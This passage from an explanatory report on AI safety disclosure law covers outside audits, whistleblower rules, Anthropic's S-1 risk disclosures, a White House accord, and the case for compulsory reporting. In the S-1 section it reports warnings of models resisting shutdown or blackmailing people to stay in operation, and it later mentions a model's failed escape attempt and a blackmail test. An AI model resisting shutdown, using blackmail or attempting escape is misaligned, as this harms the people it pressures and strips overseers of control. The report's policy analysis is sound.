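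Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Two California bills of 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. That defence might have attracted companies that would otherwise refuse an audit, but they could have chosen the least demanding certifier. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let people report auditors' misconduct.

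The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The experts work for the Commission, so the developer doesn't choose them or approve their report.

The law also affects what a developer's staff can tell auditors. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies can't punish them for reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't mention outside evaluators. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for his internal warnings, the protection might cover those warnings, but it would be much harder to apply to his conversations with METR. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the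 company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### What Anthropic has to tell investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing describes its business, finances, major contracts and the main risks of buying its shares. Investors who lose money can sue if the filing misstates a material fact or omits one needed to make the filing accurate. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

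Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks, including models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. The company also warned that if its models help build their successors, they could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models might arrive too quickly to test properly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

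Much of this repeats what Anthropic had already published in system cards, but the contracts revealed more. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, and to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Few developers have disclosed so much about their computing plans. But these are dollar figures for the whole company, so researchers can't use them to work out how much compute went into any one model.

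Securities law also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, because doing so helps protect them from lawsuits, but this makes it hard for readers to tell which risks worry a company most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. By contrast, IBTimes Australia's headline, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, highlighted the filing's warning that Anthropic might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe.

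On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an amended version of Anthropic's S-1 from two days earlier, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. But leaving the risk out could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits from shareholders.

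A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because it had warned about privacy problems in general terms without mentioning one it had already found. This gives Anthropic a reason to mention actual incidents in its filing, which cites recent ones, according to the Hindustan Times.

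Listed companies must report every quarter and file notices of certain major events. For example, they must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. But this rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems and data, so a model that broke into someone else's network wouldn't necessarily trigger it. More generally, these disclosures are meant to tell shareholders what could affect the value of their shares, so a model's failed escape attempt could matter a great deal to safety researchers without being material to investors.

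### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to Forbes. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

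On paper, the companies promised more than SB 53 requires in one respect, because California dropped its audit requirement. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". But a promise of an audit doesn't determine what the auditor may see or who may read the report. OpenAI counts its November agreements with outside evaluators towards the accord, although METR got less access than it had asked for. The state could fine a company for breaking an equivalent promise in its SB 53 framework.

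Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. California's suit relies partly on safety assurances that OpenAI chose to give the public. If the suit succeeds, companies will have a reason to keep such promises, but also to make future ones as vague as possible.

### The case for and against compulsory disclosure

The best argument for a mandate is that developers have good reasons to withhold bad news. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that companies already commonly used safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A mandate also makes missing results easier to interpret. If every developer must publish a certain result, leaving it out is a violation, and readers don't have to guess whether the test went badly or never took place.

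A mandate could also reduce the penalty for candour. If the law had required all developers to run Anthropic's blackmail test in May 2025 and publish the results on the same day, readers would have learned immediately that the problem was widespread. No current law requires this, because SB 53 and the AI Act give developers a lot of freedom to choose their tests.

Critics worry that companies will comply without telling readers anything useful. The broad categories in OpenAI's AB 2013 summary show that this can happen. More detailed rules would help, but they can go out of date. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how internal models do on two particular benchmarks, but acknowledge that these are hard to run reliably and that the best models may be close to the maximum score. If a law required those benchmarks, companies might soon have to publish scores that no longer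 distinguish one model from another. The 10²⁶ threshold could also become outdated. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

The cost of compliance is a weaker objection for now. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the small teams behind SmolLM and Apertus wrote EU summaries that passed review. Companies have more reason to object to following several sets of rules. A company could have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York, within 15 days in California, and on another schedule in the EU. SB 53 partly solves this by letting California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal law, but the state must first designate such a law.

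Developers also have constitutional and security objections. xAI is testing the constitutional ones in its suit over AB 2013. A regulator that holds details of every leading model's architecture, safeguards and known weaknesses is an attractive target for spies. The AI Act and SB 53 both require officials to restrict access, but someone could still steal the files. Regulators can lower the risk by asking for less, or by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company instead of taking copies.

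The most serious objection to compulsory reporting is that it may discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that never investigates a strange log entry doesn't discover an incident, so the 15-day reporting period never starts. Legislators could require a minimum standard of monitoring, or treat a company as having discovered whatever a competent one would have noticed. Regulators would also need enough technical staff to judge what a competent company would have noticed. In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).
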